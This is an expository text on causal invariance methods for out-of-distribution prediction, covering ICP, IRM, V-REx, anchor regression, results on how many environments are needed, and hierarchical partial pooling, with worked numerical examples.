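Peters and colleagues applied the method to gene-knockout experiments, treating undisturbed cells as one environment and cells with a deleted gene as another. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied much more in the second environment, which rules out an empty set of causes. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, which makes YPL273W a candidate cause.

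In practice, much depends on the test in step 2. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, tried tests that do not assume a linear relationship. Two natural designs that should have rejected truly stable sets 5% of the time rejected them 49% and 100% of the time. With such a test, the only step of the proof above fails. Errors in the other direction are also common. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, note that methods based on testing can be too conservative and miss real causes in small samples. Their alternative compares two explanations for each variable. Either the variable has one coefficient in the equation for Y, shared by all environments, or it has a separate link to Y in each environment. The method therefore uses differences between environments as evidence about a variable's role, not only to reject sets.

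### Learning a stable representation

ICP tests every set of variables, and 20 variables already have more than a million sets. It also needs variables that could plausibly be causes, and no single pixel of a photograph causes its label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the stable features instead of selecting them from a list. In invariant risk minimization (IRM), a model consists of a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a predictor w on top of it. The objective is

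min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible predictor on top of Φ in every training environment e.

If the best w differs between environments, then the features relate to the label differently, and Φ is not allowed.

In the core-and-shortcut example, the best prediction under squared-error loss is the average label given the features. When the core feature is +1, this average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in both environments, so the same w is best in both. When the shortcut is +1, the average is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so no single w is best in both. IRM therefore has to discard the shortcut, even though predicting from it gives a lower training loss.

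This objective is hard to optimize, because checking the condition means solving a separate learning problem in each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty in a version called IRMv1. They let w be a single number, fix it at 1, and measure how much the loss would change if w moved:

min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The slope is zero if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. For half the squared error, the slope for a model f is E[f²] − E[fY]. A model that predicts 0.5 times the core feature has a slope of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in both environments. A model that predicts 0.7 times the shortcut has a slope of 0.49 − 0.56 = −0.07 in the first environment, where its predictions are too close to zero, and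 0.49 − 0.42 = 0.07 in the second, where they are too far from zero.

IRM requires that no reprocessing of the features could improve the predictions in any environment, but the IRMv1 penalty only requires that rescaling them would not. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether an unstable model could meet this weaker requirement and still have a low training loss. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) used almost the same example to show that it could. The core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the shortcut agreed 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the test environment, the shortcut agreed only 10% of the time.

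| Model | Prediction when both features are +1 | Prediction when core is +1, shortcut is −1 | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM, rescaling condition only | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The rescaling condition selects a model that relies on the shortcut more than ERM does. By symmetry, a model here consists of two numbers, the two predictions in the table, and the condition gives one equation for each environment. The two equations have a few isolated solutions, and one of them, an unstable model, is selected because its training loss is lower than the stable model's. Adding environments of the same kind would not remove this solution, because both sides of the equation are linear in the shortcut's reliability. A model that satisfies the equation at two levels of reliability therefore satisfies it at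 all of them.

All three models predict the same class as the core feature and differ only in confidence, so their accuracy does not reveal the failure. The rescaling condition does find the correct model in the original example, where the shortcut is the stronger feature, but we cannot tell from the training loss which case we are in.

### Penalizing unequal errors

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, use a simpler signal. If a model relies on a relationship that changes, its error rate will usually differ between environments. Their method, V-REx, adds the variance of the environments' risks to the training objective. With the average risk as the other term, it minimizes

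average of Rₑ(f) + β · variance of Rₑ(f).

In the core-and-shortcut example, the shortcut's error rates are 10% and 20%. Their mean is 0.15 and their variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. The core feature's error rate is 25% in both environments, so its variance is zero. The objective is therefore

- for the shortcut: 0.15 + 0.0025β,
- for the core feature: 0.25.

The two rules score equally at β = 40. V-REx selects the shortcut below that value, as ERM does, and the core feature above it. (The published formula adds up the risks instead of averaging them, which moves the switch to β = 80.) The change is gradual if the model can mix the two rules. If it follows the shortcut in a random share p of cases, the best p is 1 up to β = 20 and 20/β after that. At β = 100, the model still follows the shortcut in a fifth of cases, and its error in deployment is 38% instead of the 25% it would have with the core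 feature alone.

In another version of the method, Krueger and colleagues go beyond group DRO by also allowing negative weights on the environments. With the environments as groups, group DRO covers only shortcut reliabilities between 80% and 90%. Taking 1.5 times the second environment minus 0.5 times the first gives an imaginary environment in which the shortcut is right 75% of the time, as often as the core feature. Any further extrapolation makes the core feature the better choice. The method therefore doesn't have to extrapolate all the way to the deployment environment, where the shortcut is right 10% of the time, which would require weights of 8 and −7.

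On Colored MNIST, the image version of this example, Krueger and colleagues report accuracies in the reversed environment of 68.7% for V-REx, 66.9% for IRM and 17.1% for ERM. However, some of these results relied on tuning with the test data. On a benchmark version of the task, with settings chosen using only the training environments, all three methods scored about 52%.

Equal errors are also a misleading goal when prediction is harder in some environments than in others. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the toxin model, in which the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The correct weight on X₁ is 1 in both, but this rule has a mean squared error of 10 in the first and 20 in the second. A rule fitted to the pooled data relies almost entirely on X₂, the effect, and its errors are about 0.92 and 0.96. This second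 rule scores better under V-REx at every β, since its errors are both lower and more equal. ICP also rejects X₁, because it requires the same distribution of errors in every environment. IRM can still accept X₁, because it compares only the best predictions across environments, not their accuracy.

V-REx has an advantage over IRM under X-shift. The full set of features then satisfies IRM's condition, so IRM adds nothing to ordinary training, but V-REx still gives more weight to the environments where the model does badly. V-REx did significantly better than IRM in variants of Colored MNIST that also changed how often certain digits or colours appeared.

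### A scale between ordinary regression and full invariance

With IRM and V-REx, the size of the penalty has no direct meaning, and a developer without target data has little to go on in choosing it. *Anchor regression* (2018) has a similar setting, called γ, that corresponds to the strength of the shift the user wants to withstand. An anchor is a variable that influences the data without being influenced by them, such as the environment an example came from. Let r be the error of a linear prediction and r̄ₑ its average in environment e. Anchor regression minimizes

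average of (r − r̄ₑ)² + γ · average of r̄ₑ².

The first term is the error within environments, and the second is the error that differs systematically between them. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the mean squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. As γ grows, the average error must approach zero in every environment.

For linear models in which environments shift the averages of variables, this objective equals the largest mean squared error under any shift of the same kind up to √γ times as strong as those in training. Setting γ = 9 therefore guards against shifts up to three times as strong.

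In the toxin equations, if the blood analyser reads 1 unit too high at one hospital and 1 unit too low at the other, the best weight on the blood test is 1/(2 + γ), and the remaining weight goes to X₁. The table gives the mean squared error for different miscalibrations in deployment.

| Method | Weight on the blood test | Off by 1 unit | Off by 3 units | Off by 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 11.67 |
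| Anchor regression (γ = 9) | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| Cause only (γ → ∞) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Using only the cause is best if the analyser might be off by any amount. If it will never be off by more than 3 units, ignoring the blood test wastes information, and the model with γ = 9 does better across the whole range. The guarantee does not cover other kinds of change, so γ would provide no information about the size of the error if the next analyser were noisier instead of miscalibrated, or if exposure began to cause more damage.

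### Do causal predictors travel better?

The examples so far were built to contain an unstable effect. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 real prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was already divided into environments, some for training and others only for testing.

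They used published research and advice from a medical practitioner to sort the features. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. A broader "arguably causal" set added features whose influence is only plausible or runs both ways. For diabetes, the causal features included education and former smoking. They classified obesity as arguably causal because treating diabetes with insulin can also cause weight gain, and high blood pressure as anti-causal because diabetes causes it. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different feature sets, using standard methods such as XGBoost and methods designed for distribution shift. They chose each model's settings with data from the training environments.

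Models with all the features had the best accuracy in new environments in all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal set came second and the strictly causal set last. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome. Accuracy also dropped significantly less between old and new environments with all features than with causal features in 7 tasks. The drop was smaller with causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model always predicted the most common outcome. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments.

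IRM, V-REx and three related methods did no better than standard models that used the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where they could run. ICP reported causes in only one of six tasks, which is consistent with its guarantee because the guarantee allows it to report none.

The causal sets were small, which might make the comparison unfair. For hospital mortality, they contained 5 of 7,491 features. But the broader set had 1,445 and still did not beat the full set. In case they had misclassified some features, Nastl and Hardt also removed single features from the causal sets, added single features to the broader ones, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Almost none of these beat the full set. The exception was in a task about whether students answer a question correctly, where dropping the skill being tested improved accuracy in new environments, even though that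 feature is almost certainly a cause.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by re-examining the three tasks where causal features had fallen furthest behind. Many features classed as causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relationship with the outcome. Many of the non-causal features had hardly changed. They conclude from the experiment that the assumptions behind causal prediction did not hold in these data, because the labels were wrong or important causes were missing. The theory of Peters and colleagues offers a third possible explanation, which is that an incomplete set of causes need not have a stable relationship to Y, and a single feature is nearly always an incomplete set.

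Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which the non-causal features either kept their relationship to the outcome or reversed it. The model with all features performed better in the first case, and the causal model performed better in the second. Nobody disputes this, and Nastl and Hardt's own simulations also show that causal features do better only under a strong shift. The two sides disagree mainly about what needs explaining. In their reply, Machlanski and colleagues defend the theory, which Nastl and Hardt say they do not contradict. They do not meet Nastl and Hardt's challenge to offer a real dataset in which choosing features by their causal role would have helped.

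Nastl and Hardt suggest one reason for their results. If environments differ only in how common each kind of input is, the best predictor in one is the best in all, and discarding features can only hurt. This cannot fully explain results on tabular data like theirs, because Y|X-shifts caused most of the large performance losses between US states in the WhyShift data. If a cause missing from the data makes even the causal features' relationships with the outcome shift, a causal model discards the information in the other features without becoming more stable.

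A developer who can label a few target cases can use them to choose which relationships to rely on. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with a large source dataset, a small labelled target sample, and several feature sets that might be stable. One example is predicting skin cancer in a new population, where a symptom may or may not have the same relationship to the disease. Training one model for each feature set on the source data and using the target sample only to choose among them can need far fewer target labels than training on the target from scratch.

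The number of labelled target cases needed to choose the best candidate depends on the gap Δ between its error on the target and the others'. With enough source data and a limited X-shift, about 1/Δ cases are enough, up to constants and a factor that grows slowly with the number of candidates. Ordinary cross-validation may need about 1/Δ². For a gap of 0.01, these are roughly 100 and 10,000 cases. Kostin and colleagues prove that with many fewer than 1/Δ cases, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate, even with unlimited source data. Causal knowledge is easiest to use under strong shifts, because they produce large gaps, and this is also when it matters most.

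## How many environments are needed, and how different must they be?

Suppose the shortcut in the core-and-shortcut example agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, instead of 90% in one and 80% in the other. The core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in both, so the two environments would have the same distribution. The shortcut's relationship to the label would look as stable as the core feature's, and ICP and IRM would have no basis for dropping the shortcut. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove that if the shortcuts in a linear model with any number of features relate to the label identically in every environment, comparing environments cannot separate them from the core features at any sample size.

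### Counting environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied IRM with unlimited data from each environment, so only the number of environments matters. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and each feature is normally distributed around a mean that changes sign with the label. This mean is the same in every environment for core features but differs between environments for the d_e shortcut features. The learner sees a linear mixture of all the features. If there are more than d_e environments, IRM finds the best predictor based on core features alone, apart from degenerate cases. With d_e or fewer, its best solution relies on shortcuts.

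An example with two shortcuts shows why. The table gives averages for cases labelled +1, and every feature has independent noise with variance 1.

| Environment | Average of shortcut 1 | Average of shortcut 2 | Average of their sum | Best weight on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With only environments 1 and 2 in the training data, each shortcut's relation to the label changes between them, but the relation of their sum does not, so IRM does not rule out the sum. If a single core feature has an average of 1, it gives 84% accuracy alone, the sum gives 98%, and the two together give 99%, so IRM uses both. If the shortcuts reverse in deployment, with averages of −2 and −1, that model's accuracy falls to about 7%, while the core feature alone still gives 84%. Adding environment 3 to the training data rules out the sum, because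 the best weight on the sum is different there.

When the noise is equal across environments, a weighted sum of shortcuts passes the invariance test if its average is the same in every environment. This condition gives one equation per environment, with one adjustable weight per shortcut, so a solution exists unless there are more environments than shortcuts. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more shortcuts than available environments.

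Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result for nonlinear models by constructing one that uses only core features in a ball around the centre of each training environment and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 100 shortcuts, these balls can contain all but about 4 in a million of the training examples, so IRM's penalty on this model is tiny. In a new environment whose centre is far enough from the old ones, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the shortcuts reverse strongly enough there, the error rate can exceed 97%. They extend the result to V-REx and similar methods, and argue that if the training environments covered all possible ones, ERM or DRO should do just as well.

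The construction proves that a bad model can score well on IRM's objective but leaves open whether training would find that model. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction also relies on environments that barely overlap.

### When two environments are enough

Kamath and colleagues have a result that seems to contradict this count. It applies to families of environments in which inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probability of each combination is an analytic function of a few settings, such as the shortcut's reliability. (The values of an analytic function in any small region determine it everywhere.) In such a family, almost any two environments are enough, meaning that a representation that meets IRM's original condition in both also meets it throughout the family.

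The two results differ because of the number of candidate representations. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and an unstable grouping would still look stable in a second environment only by coincidence. Rosenfeld's features are continuous, so there are infinitely many weighted sums, and for any two environments, one of them can fit both. The number of environments needed therefore depends on how flexible the representation is.

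It also depends on the family behaving the same way outside the range seen in training. Kamath and colleagues construct a family that changes continuously but not analytically. Even infinitely many training environments covering the first quarter of its range are not enough to determine which relationships hold in the rest.

Adding environments also cannot fix the IRMv1 penalty unless the shortcut is weaker in the new ones. In the example where IRMv1 selected an unstable model, the shortcut was wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other. IRMv1 would select the correct model only if the shortcut's average error rate across environments were between 29% and 71%.

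IRM's original condition can also fail if more than one predictor satisfies it. Kamath and colleagues describe two predictors, f₁ and f₂, that both have a stable relationship with the label. f₁ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while f₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where the environment parameter θ lies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects f₂, whose loss approaches 0.50 in the worst environment.

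No relationship is exactly stable in a finite sample. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which IRM learns the correct model and changed the features' reliabilities by at most half a percentage point to simulate sampling noise. When they enforced the rescaling condition exactly, IRM learned to predict zero for every input. In practice, the penalty has to be loose enough to tolerate such noise and can become stricter only as the sample grows.

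### Which sets of variables are stable

ICP tests sets of recorded variables for stability instead of learning a representation. According to Patel, if Y's own equation never changes and the environments meet two conditions, the sets that should pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its descendants (the variables that Y influences, directly or through other variables).

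Usually, several sets of variables are stable. In the toxin example, where exposure X₁ causes organ damage Y and a blood test X₂ reflects it, adding the patient's birth month to X₁ would still give a stable set. The direct causes are the smallest stable set. Zhang and colleagues find the same ambiguity in their Bayesian method when the data include irrelevant variables, and add a feature selection step to remove them. The extra variables do little harm to prediction because they carry no information about Y beyond what its causes provide.

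One of the two conditions, which Patel calls descendant activation, is that every set that includes a descendant of Y must have a relationship to Y that differs between at least two environments. This holds if, for each descendant, some environment changes a mechanism on the path from Y to it. Hospitals A and B in the toxin example do not meet the condition because both use the same kind of blood analyser. {X₁, X₂} therefore passed there, and can be ruled out only by adding hospital C, which has a less precise analyser.

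The other condition, parent activation, requires the same of every set that omits a direct cause. Hospitals A and C do not meet it because exposure has the same distribution at both, so the empty set passed. Even changing the distribution of every cause is not always enough. If organ damage has a ceiling, one toxin may push patients so close to it that changes in another toxin have no visible effect.

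For linear models with normal noise, Zhang and colleagues give computable versions of these conditions. In the toxin example, the variance that exposure contributes to Y is 1 at hospital A and 4 at hospital B, so leaving exposure out makes a difference. The squared effect of Y on the blood test, divided by the noise variance, is 1 at hospitals A and B but 1/4 at hospital C, so including the test makes a difference once C is in the data. Zhang and colleagues add a third condition that rules out cases where a descendant exactly compensates for an omitted cause.

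Patel simulated what happens when environments change fewer of a target's direct causes, using 1,000 variables, four direct causes and five environments. The score was the number of variables in both the reported set and the true set, divided by the number in either. ICP's rule of reporting only the variables common to all passing sets scored 0.41 when every environment except the undisturbed one changed every cause. It scored 0.15 when each cause changed in only one environment, and 0.03 when no cause changed. The rule mostly returned no variables rather than wrong ones, averaging at most 0.12 false causes per run.

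Both conditions are easier to satisfy when environments differ a lot, but large differences also make stability harder to test. The two badly calibrated tests mentioned earlier come from Patel's comparison on simulated data, which used the true set of causes and a nominal false-positive rate of 0.05. In the "saturating" data, Y has a ceiling. The last column shows how often each test detected a descendant added to the full set of causes.

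| Test | False positives, linear | False positives, saturating | Descendant detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare errors among cases with similar predictions | 0.493 | 0.240 | 0.81 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.00 |
| Flexible regression, compare all errors | 0.060 | 0.160 | 0.86 |
| Flexible regression, compare errors among cases with similar inputs | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.28 |

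The test in the top row fits one regression to the pooled data and compares its errors between environments. Two cases can have the same predicted value but very different inputs, so a difference in inputs can look like a difference in the relationship. The generalised covariance measure also requires predicting which environment each case came from. When environments are far apart, the inputs predict the environment almost perfectly, and the approximations behind the test no longer hold. Patel chose the test in the bottom row, which has the most consistent false-positive rate but misses most of the added descendants.

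These experiments all use simulated data. Patel also tried to build a benchmark from real data, but the tests lost their calibration there.

### Size and direction

Zhou and colleagues measure how much environments differ with a separation parameter γ (unrelated to the γ in anchor regression). In their model of d features, the core features span k dimensions and the shortcuts span the other d − k. Among cases with the same core features, each shortcut has an average in every environment, and its gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of these averages. The parameter γ is the largest gap for any shortcut, averaged over the values of the core features as a root mean square.

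A large γ is not enough, because it may come from a single shortcut while others never change. The table with two shortcuts shows a subtler case. The largest gap in either shortcut's average is 1, with or without environment 3, so γ stays the same. But environments 1 and 2 differ only in the direction (1, −1), which leaves the sum of the shortcuts unchanged. Environment 3 adds differences in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Zhou and colleagues combine the differences into a matrix,

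F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summing over all pairs of environments,

where μₑ describes how the shortcuts depend on the label in environment e. The smallest eigenvalue of F measures the variation in the direction that changes least. It is 0 for environments 1 and 2, and 1 for all three.

A set of |E| environments can differ in at most |E| − 1 independent directions. Exposing all d − k shortcut directions therefore takes at least d − k + 1 environments, which agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues' count. Fewer can be enough if the shortcuts vary in only a few directions.

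When the smallest eigenvalue is at least proportional to γ², and the data are normal and meet some further regularity conditions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E|γ²).

With fewer than half this many samples per environment, no method can avoid a large error in the worst case. With more than twice as many, the best method's expected squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size. The term k(d − k) is the number of parameters needed to specify which k dimensions are the core ones. For 4 dimensions out of 20, it is 64. Multiplying the formula by |E| gives the total sample, which is proportional to k(d − k)/γ². Spreading the same data over more environments therefore doesn't reduce the total needed unless the new environments differ in new ways. Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter.

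In their simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features identified from 20% to 100%. The 20% is no better than chance, since 4 of the 20 features were core. The results on images are harder to interpret. With 2,000 Colored MNIST images, moving from the least to the most diverse training environments raised worst-group accuracy from 54% to 76% for ERM and from 61% to 84% for IRM. Since ERM gained almost as much as IRM, most of the benefit of diverse data did not depend on an invariance method. IRM's seven-point lead in the least diverse case must also have come from something other than diversity, because colour was equally reliable in all the training environments.

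### Possible in principle but too slow to compute

Even when the data are sufficient to identify the stable features, finding them may take too long. An exhaustive search over sets of 4 features must check 4,845 sets when there are 20 features, and more than 41 billion when there are 1,000. Faster methods can require more data. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best polynomial-time method, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size, needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

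They prove that such a gap can be unavoidable, even with only two environments. In some datasets with a single stable direction, exhaustive search can find that direction from a moderate number of examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it even approximately from the same number.

Zhou and colleagues' proof rests on an assumption they call the samplable supervised sparse recovery primitive. Under this assumption, we can quickly generate data in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few variables among many, and exhaustive search can recover this combination, but no polynomial-time algorithm can. They motivate the assumption with the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Computer scientists widely believe that this problem is hard when the group is small. But Zhou and colleagues do not derive their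 assumption from it, and they note that in a simple linear version, each variable's correlation with the label reveals the hidden combination.

Zhou and colleagues build the hard datasets by adding one shortcut whose strength differs between environments. The shortcut is easy to detect, but the hidden combination is hard to find and would be just as hard to find in a single environment. The theorem therefore shows that having several environments need not make a hard search easier, not that invariance itself makes learning slow. They also list cases where fast methods work, for example when the correlation with the label visibly changes between environments for every shortcut but not for any core feature.

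### Environments drawn from a population

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat the training environments as a random sample from a population, such as all the hospitals in a country. They look for a predictor with an error of at most τ in all but a small share of that population, which is a more modest goal than working in every possible environment. They assume only that some predictor in the class under consideration does reasonably well everywhere, and make no assumptions about causes or shortcuts.

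ERM can fail at this. Suppose one predictor has an error of 0.3 in every environment, and a second has an error of 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second, because its average error is 0.25. Dwork and colleagues instead minimize the highest error in any training environment, which is group DRO's objective with environments as groups. This selects the first predictor unless every sampled environment comes from the half where the second has no error. With five environments, the chance of that is about 3%.

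In general, the number of environments needed depends on the domain shattering dimension. A set of environments is shattered, at threshold τ and with margin α, if for every way of splitting it into two parts, some predictor has an error below τ − α in every environment in one part and above τ in every environment in the other. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. Good performance on some members of a shattered set is no evidence of good performance on the others. For the two predictors above, the dimension is 1 at τ = 0.4 and α = 0.05. The uneven predictor does badly in every environment in its hard half, so seeing one of them is enough to rule it out.

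With n training environments and a dimension of D, the share of the population where the error exceeds τ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

This requires a predictor whose error is slightly below τ − α everywhere, and enough data from each environment to estimate errors accurately. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if the family of environments is slightly enlarged. Ignoring constants and logarithms, covering 95% of hospitals takes about 20 training hospitals per unit of dimension.

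They then show that the domain shattering dimension is at most of the order of V log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of predictors is. Any class that can be learned from a finite sample in one environment can therefore also generalize to new ones in this sense, and it may need far fewer environments than this bound suggests. For example, the domain shattering dimension is 1 if all the environments are sufficiently similar.

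The guarantee covers only new environments from the same population, so it does not apply to the deployment environment in the core-and-shortcut example. Hospitals that volunteer their data may not be a random sample of hospitals either.

### Checks to make before using an invariance method

Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating diversity from an ordinary ERM model. Their method calculates the correlation between each feature in the network's second-to-last layer and the label in every environment, then takes the difference between each feature's highest and lowest correlations. The estimate is the median of these differences. The method requires knowing which environment each example came from, which generally cannot be determined from pooled data alone. The table compares the estimate with IRM's worst-group accuracy.

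| Dataset | Estimate, less diverse | Accuracy | Estimate, more diverse | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.12 | 61% | 0.45 | 84% |
| CelebA | 0.18 | 82% | 0.38 | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 74% | 0.42 | 86% |

The estimate and the accuracy rise together, but in the more diverse versions of CelebA and Waterbirds, the researchers removed the bias that all the environments shared, which also helps ERM. The estimate also has no universal cut-off. In the less diverse version of Colored MNIST, colour was equally reliable in every environment, so an estimate of 0.12 can occur without any useful diversity. Randomly shuffling the environment labels and repeating the calculation shows what value to expect by chance.

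A median can also miss a single changing shortcut among hundreds of stable features, so the individual differences are worth checking. In the core-and-shortcut example, the core feature's correlation with the label is 0.5 in both environments, while the shortcut's falls from 0.8 to 0.6. An invariance method can use this pattern, in which one feature's correlation stays steady while others vary. If no correlation varies beyond the chance level, Zhou and colleagues recommend collecting data from different environments before collecting more from similar ones.

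Counting the environments is another simple check. Five hospitals can differ in at most four independent directions, so if more than four kinds of shortcut might vary, some combination could still look stable. The smallest eigenvalue of F, calculated from the learned features, shows whether the available environments fail to reveal such a combination. Because the sample-size formula has an unknown constant, it is more useful for comparing data-collection plans than for deciding whether a dataset is large enough.

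Before relying on a test of stability, we can also train a classifier to predict the environment from the inputs. If the classifier is nearly always right, the environments hardly overlap, and the test may be as unreliable as the worst ones in Patel's comparison. We can measure the test's false-positive rate directly by keeping the real inputs and simulating new outcomes for all environments from one fitted model. The relationship between inputs and outcomes is then the same in every environment, so a test at the 5% level should reject stability in about 5% of the simulated datasets. If it rejects stability in half of them, a rejection on the real outcomes is weak evidence that the relationship changed.

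## What if the relationship being predicted differs from place to place?

Invariance methods look for features whose relationship to the outcome is the same everywhere, but such features may not exist. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) gives the example of predicting pneumonia diagnoses from chest X-rays when hospitals use different diagnostic criteria. Suppose one hospital diagnoses pneumonia when 10% of the lung looks cloudy and another only at 20%. A patient at 15% gets the diagnosis at the first hospital but not at the second. Any representation is a function of the image, so it has the same value at both hospitals and can't make the label independent of the hospital. Discarding more of the image doesn't help, because even if the representation discards everything, the overall rate of diagnosis is still lower at the stricter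 hospital.

Two options remain. A model can predict well on average over hospitals, or it can use some information about the hospital it is in.

### Hidden causes that differ between environments

A variable missing from the data can have the same effect as a difference in criteria. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome. For example, hospitals with sicker patients may give higher doses of a drug. Let U be how sick a hospital's patients are, X a patient's dose, and Y = 10 + X − 3U the patient's recovery score.

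| Hospital | Sickness U | Average dose | Average recovery | Effect of one more unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 8 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 6 | +1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | +1 |

Within each hospital, patients on higher doses recover better, but hospitals with higher average doses have worse recovery. If doses vary little within each hospital, a line fitted to the pooled data therefore slopes downwards, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues, ERM learned the wrong direction, and IRM, V-REx and group DRO behaved similarly. A linear model recovered the right direction when it also received summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean. In the table, the average dose equals U, so Y = 10 + X − 3 × (average dose) holds at every hospital. Adding information about the environment has produced a stable relationship that the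 original inputs lacked, but it holds only while average dose tracks sickness in the same way.

Reddy and colleagues also argue that hidden confounding is common in real data, but their evidence is weak. For eight tabular datasets, they estimate how much information the environment gives about the outcome once the inputs are known. Seven of the estimates are between 1.9 and 2.1, but a yes-or-no outcome carries at most 1 bit, so these estimates cannot be right. Their theorem in favour of learning environment-specific relationships also has a problem, because its proof combines two inequalities that can both hold only if knowing the environment leaves the amount of information in the features unchanged. This condition is not met in the dose example.

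Their simulation with proxies, which are recorded variables that reflect the hidden one, is more convincing. Adding proxies reduced both the error and the Y|X-shift, much as adding the English proficiency column did for incomes in Puerto Rico.

### Between one model and many

The most direct way to keep the differences is to train a separate model for each hospital, but each model then has little data, and a new hospital has no model. Partial pooling is a compromise that statisticians have long used for grouped data, in hierarchical or mixed-effects models. It treats the hospitals' differences as random draws from one distribution and uses the spread of that distribution to set how much weight each hospital's own data gets.

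Take a model that predicts how many days patients will stay. Because discharge policies differ, stays at hospital e are longer than predicted by aₑ days on average. Across hospitals, aₑ has mean 0 and variance τ², and individual stays vary around their hospital's average with variance σ². A new hospital has m labelled cases, which exceed the predictions by d days on average. If it corrects future predictions by w × d, the expected squared error of the correction is

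w²σ²/m + (1 − w)²τ².

The first term comes from the noise in an average of m cases, and the second from the part of the real difference that the correction leaves out. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = mτ² / (mτ² + σ²).

This is called the shrinkage weight because it shrinks the hospital's own estimate towards the overall average. The table uses τ² = 1 and σ² = 4.

| Labelled cases m | Weight w | Error with no correction | Error with full correction | Error with partial pooling |
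|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | not available | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If the first four patients stay an average of 2 days longer than predicted, the hospital should add 1 day to its predictions. If the average difference is still 2 days after 36 patients, it should add 1.8 days.

The weight depends on τ², which we have to estimate from the training hospitals. With n cases at each, the hospitals' observed averages have variance τ² + σ²/n, so we can estimate τ² by subtracting σ²/n from the sample variance of those averages. Five hospitals give only a rough estimate, however many cases each has.

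### Averaging over environments in a neural network

Slavutsky and Blei apply this idea to neural networks, for use in a new environment with no labels. For a yes-or-no outcome, one version of their random-intercept model is

log-odds of Y in environment e = g(x) + aₑ,

where g is a network that all environments share and aₑ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². Training does not settle on a value for each aₑ. It chooses g and τ² to make the training labels as likely as possible, averaging over the values that each aₑ could take. Predictions for a new hospital average over the same distribution.

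Averaging over hospitals makes predictions less confident. If g(x) is 2, the probability of disease is 88% at a hospital with aₑ = 0. Suppose aₑ is +2 at half of hospitals and −2 at the rest. The probability is then 98% at the first group and 50% at the second, so the right prediction for an unknown hospital is 74%. Averaging does not change the predicted class here, and Slavutsky and Blei show that the same is true for any symmetric model of a yes-or-no outcome. In such cases, averaging matters only to someone who uses the probabilities.

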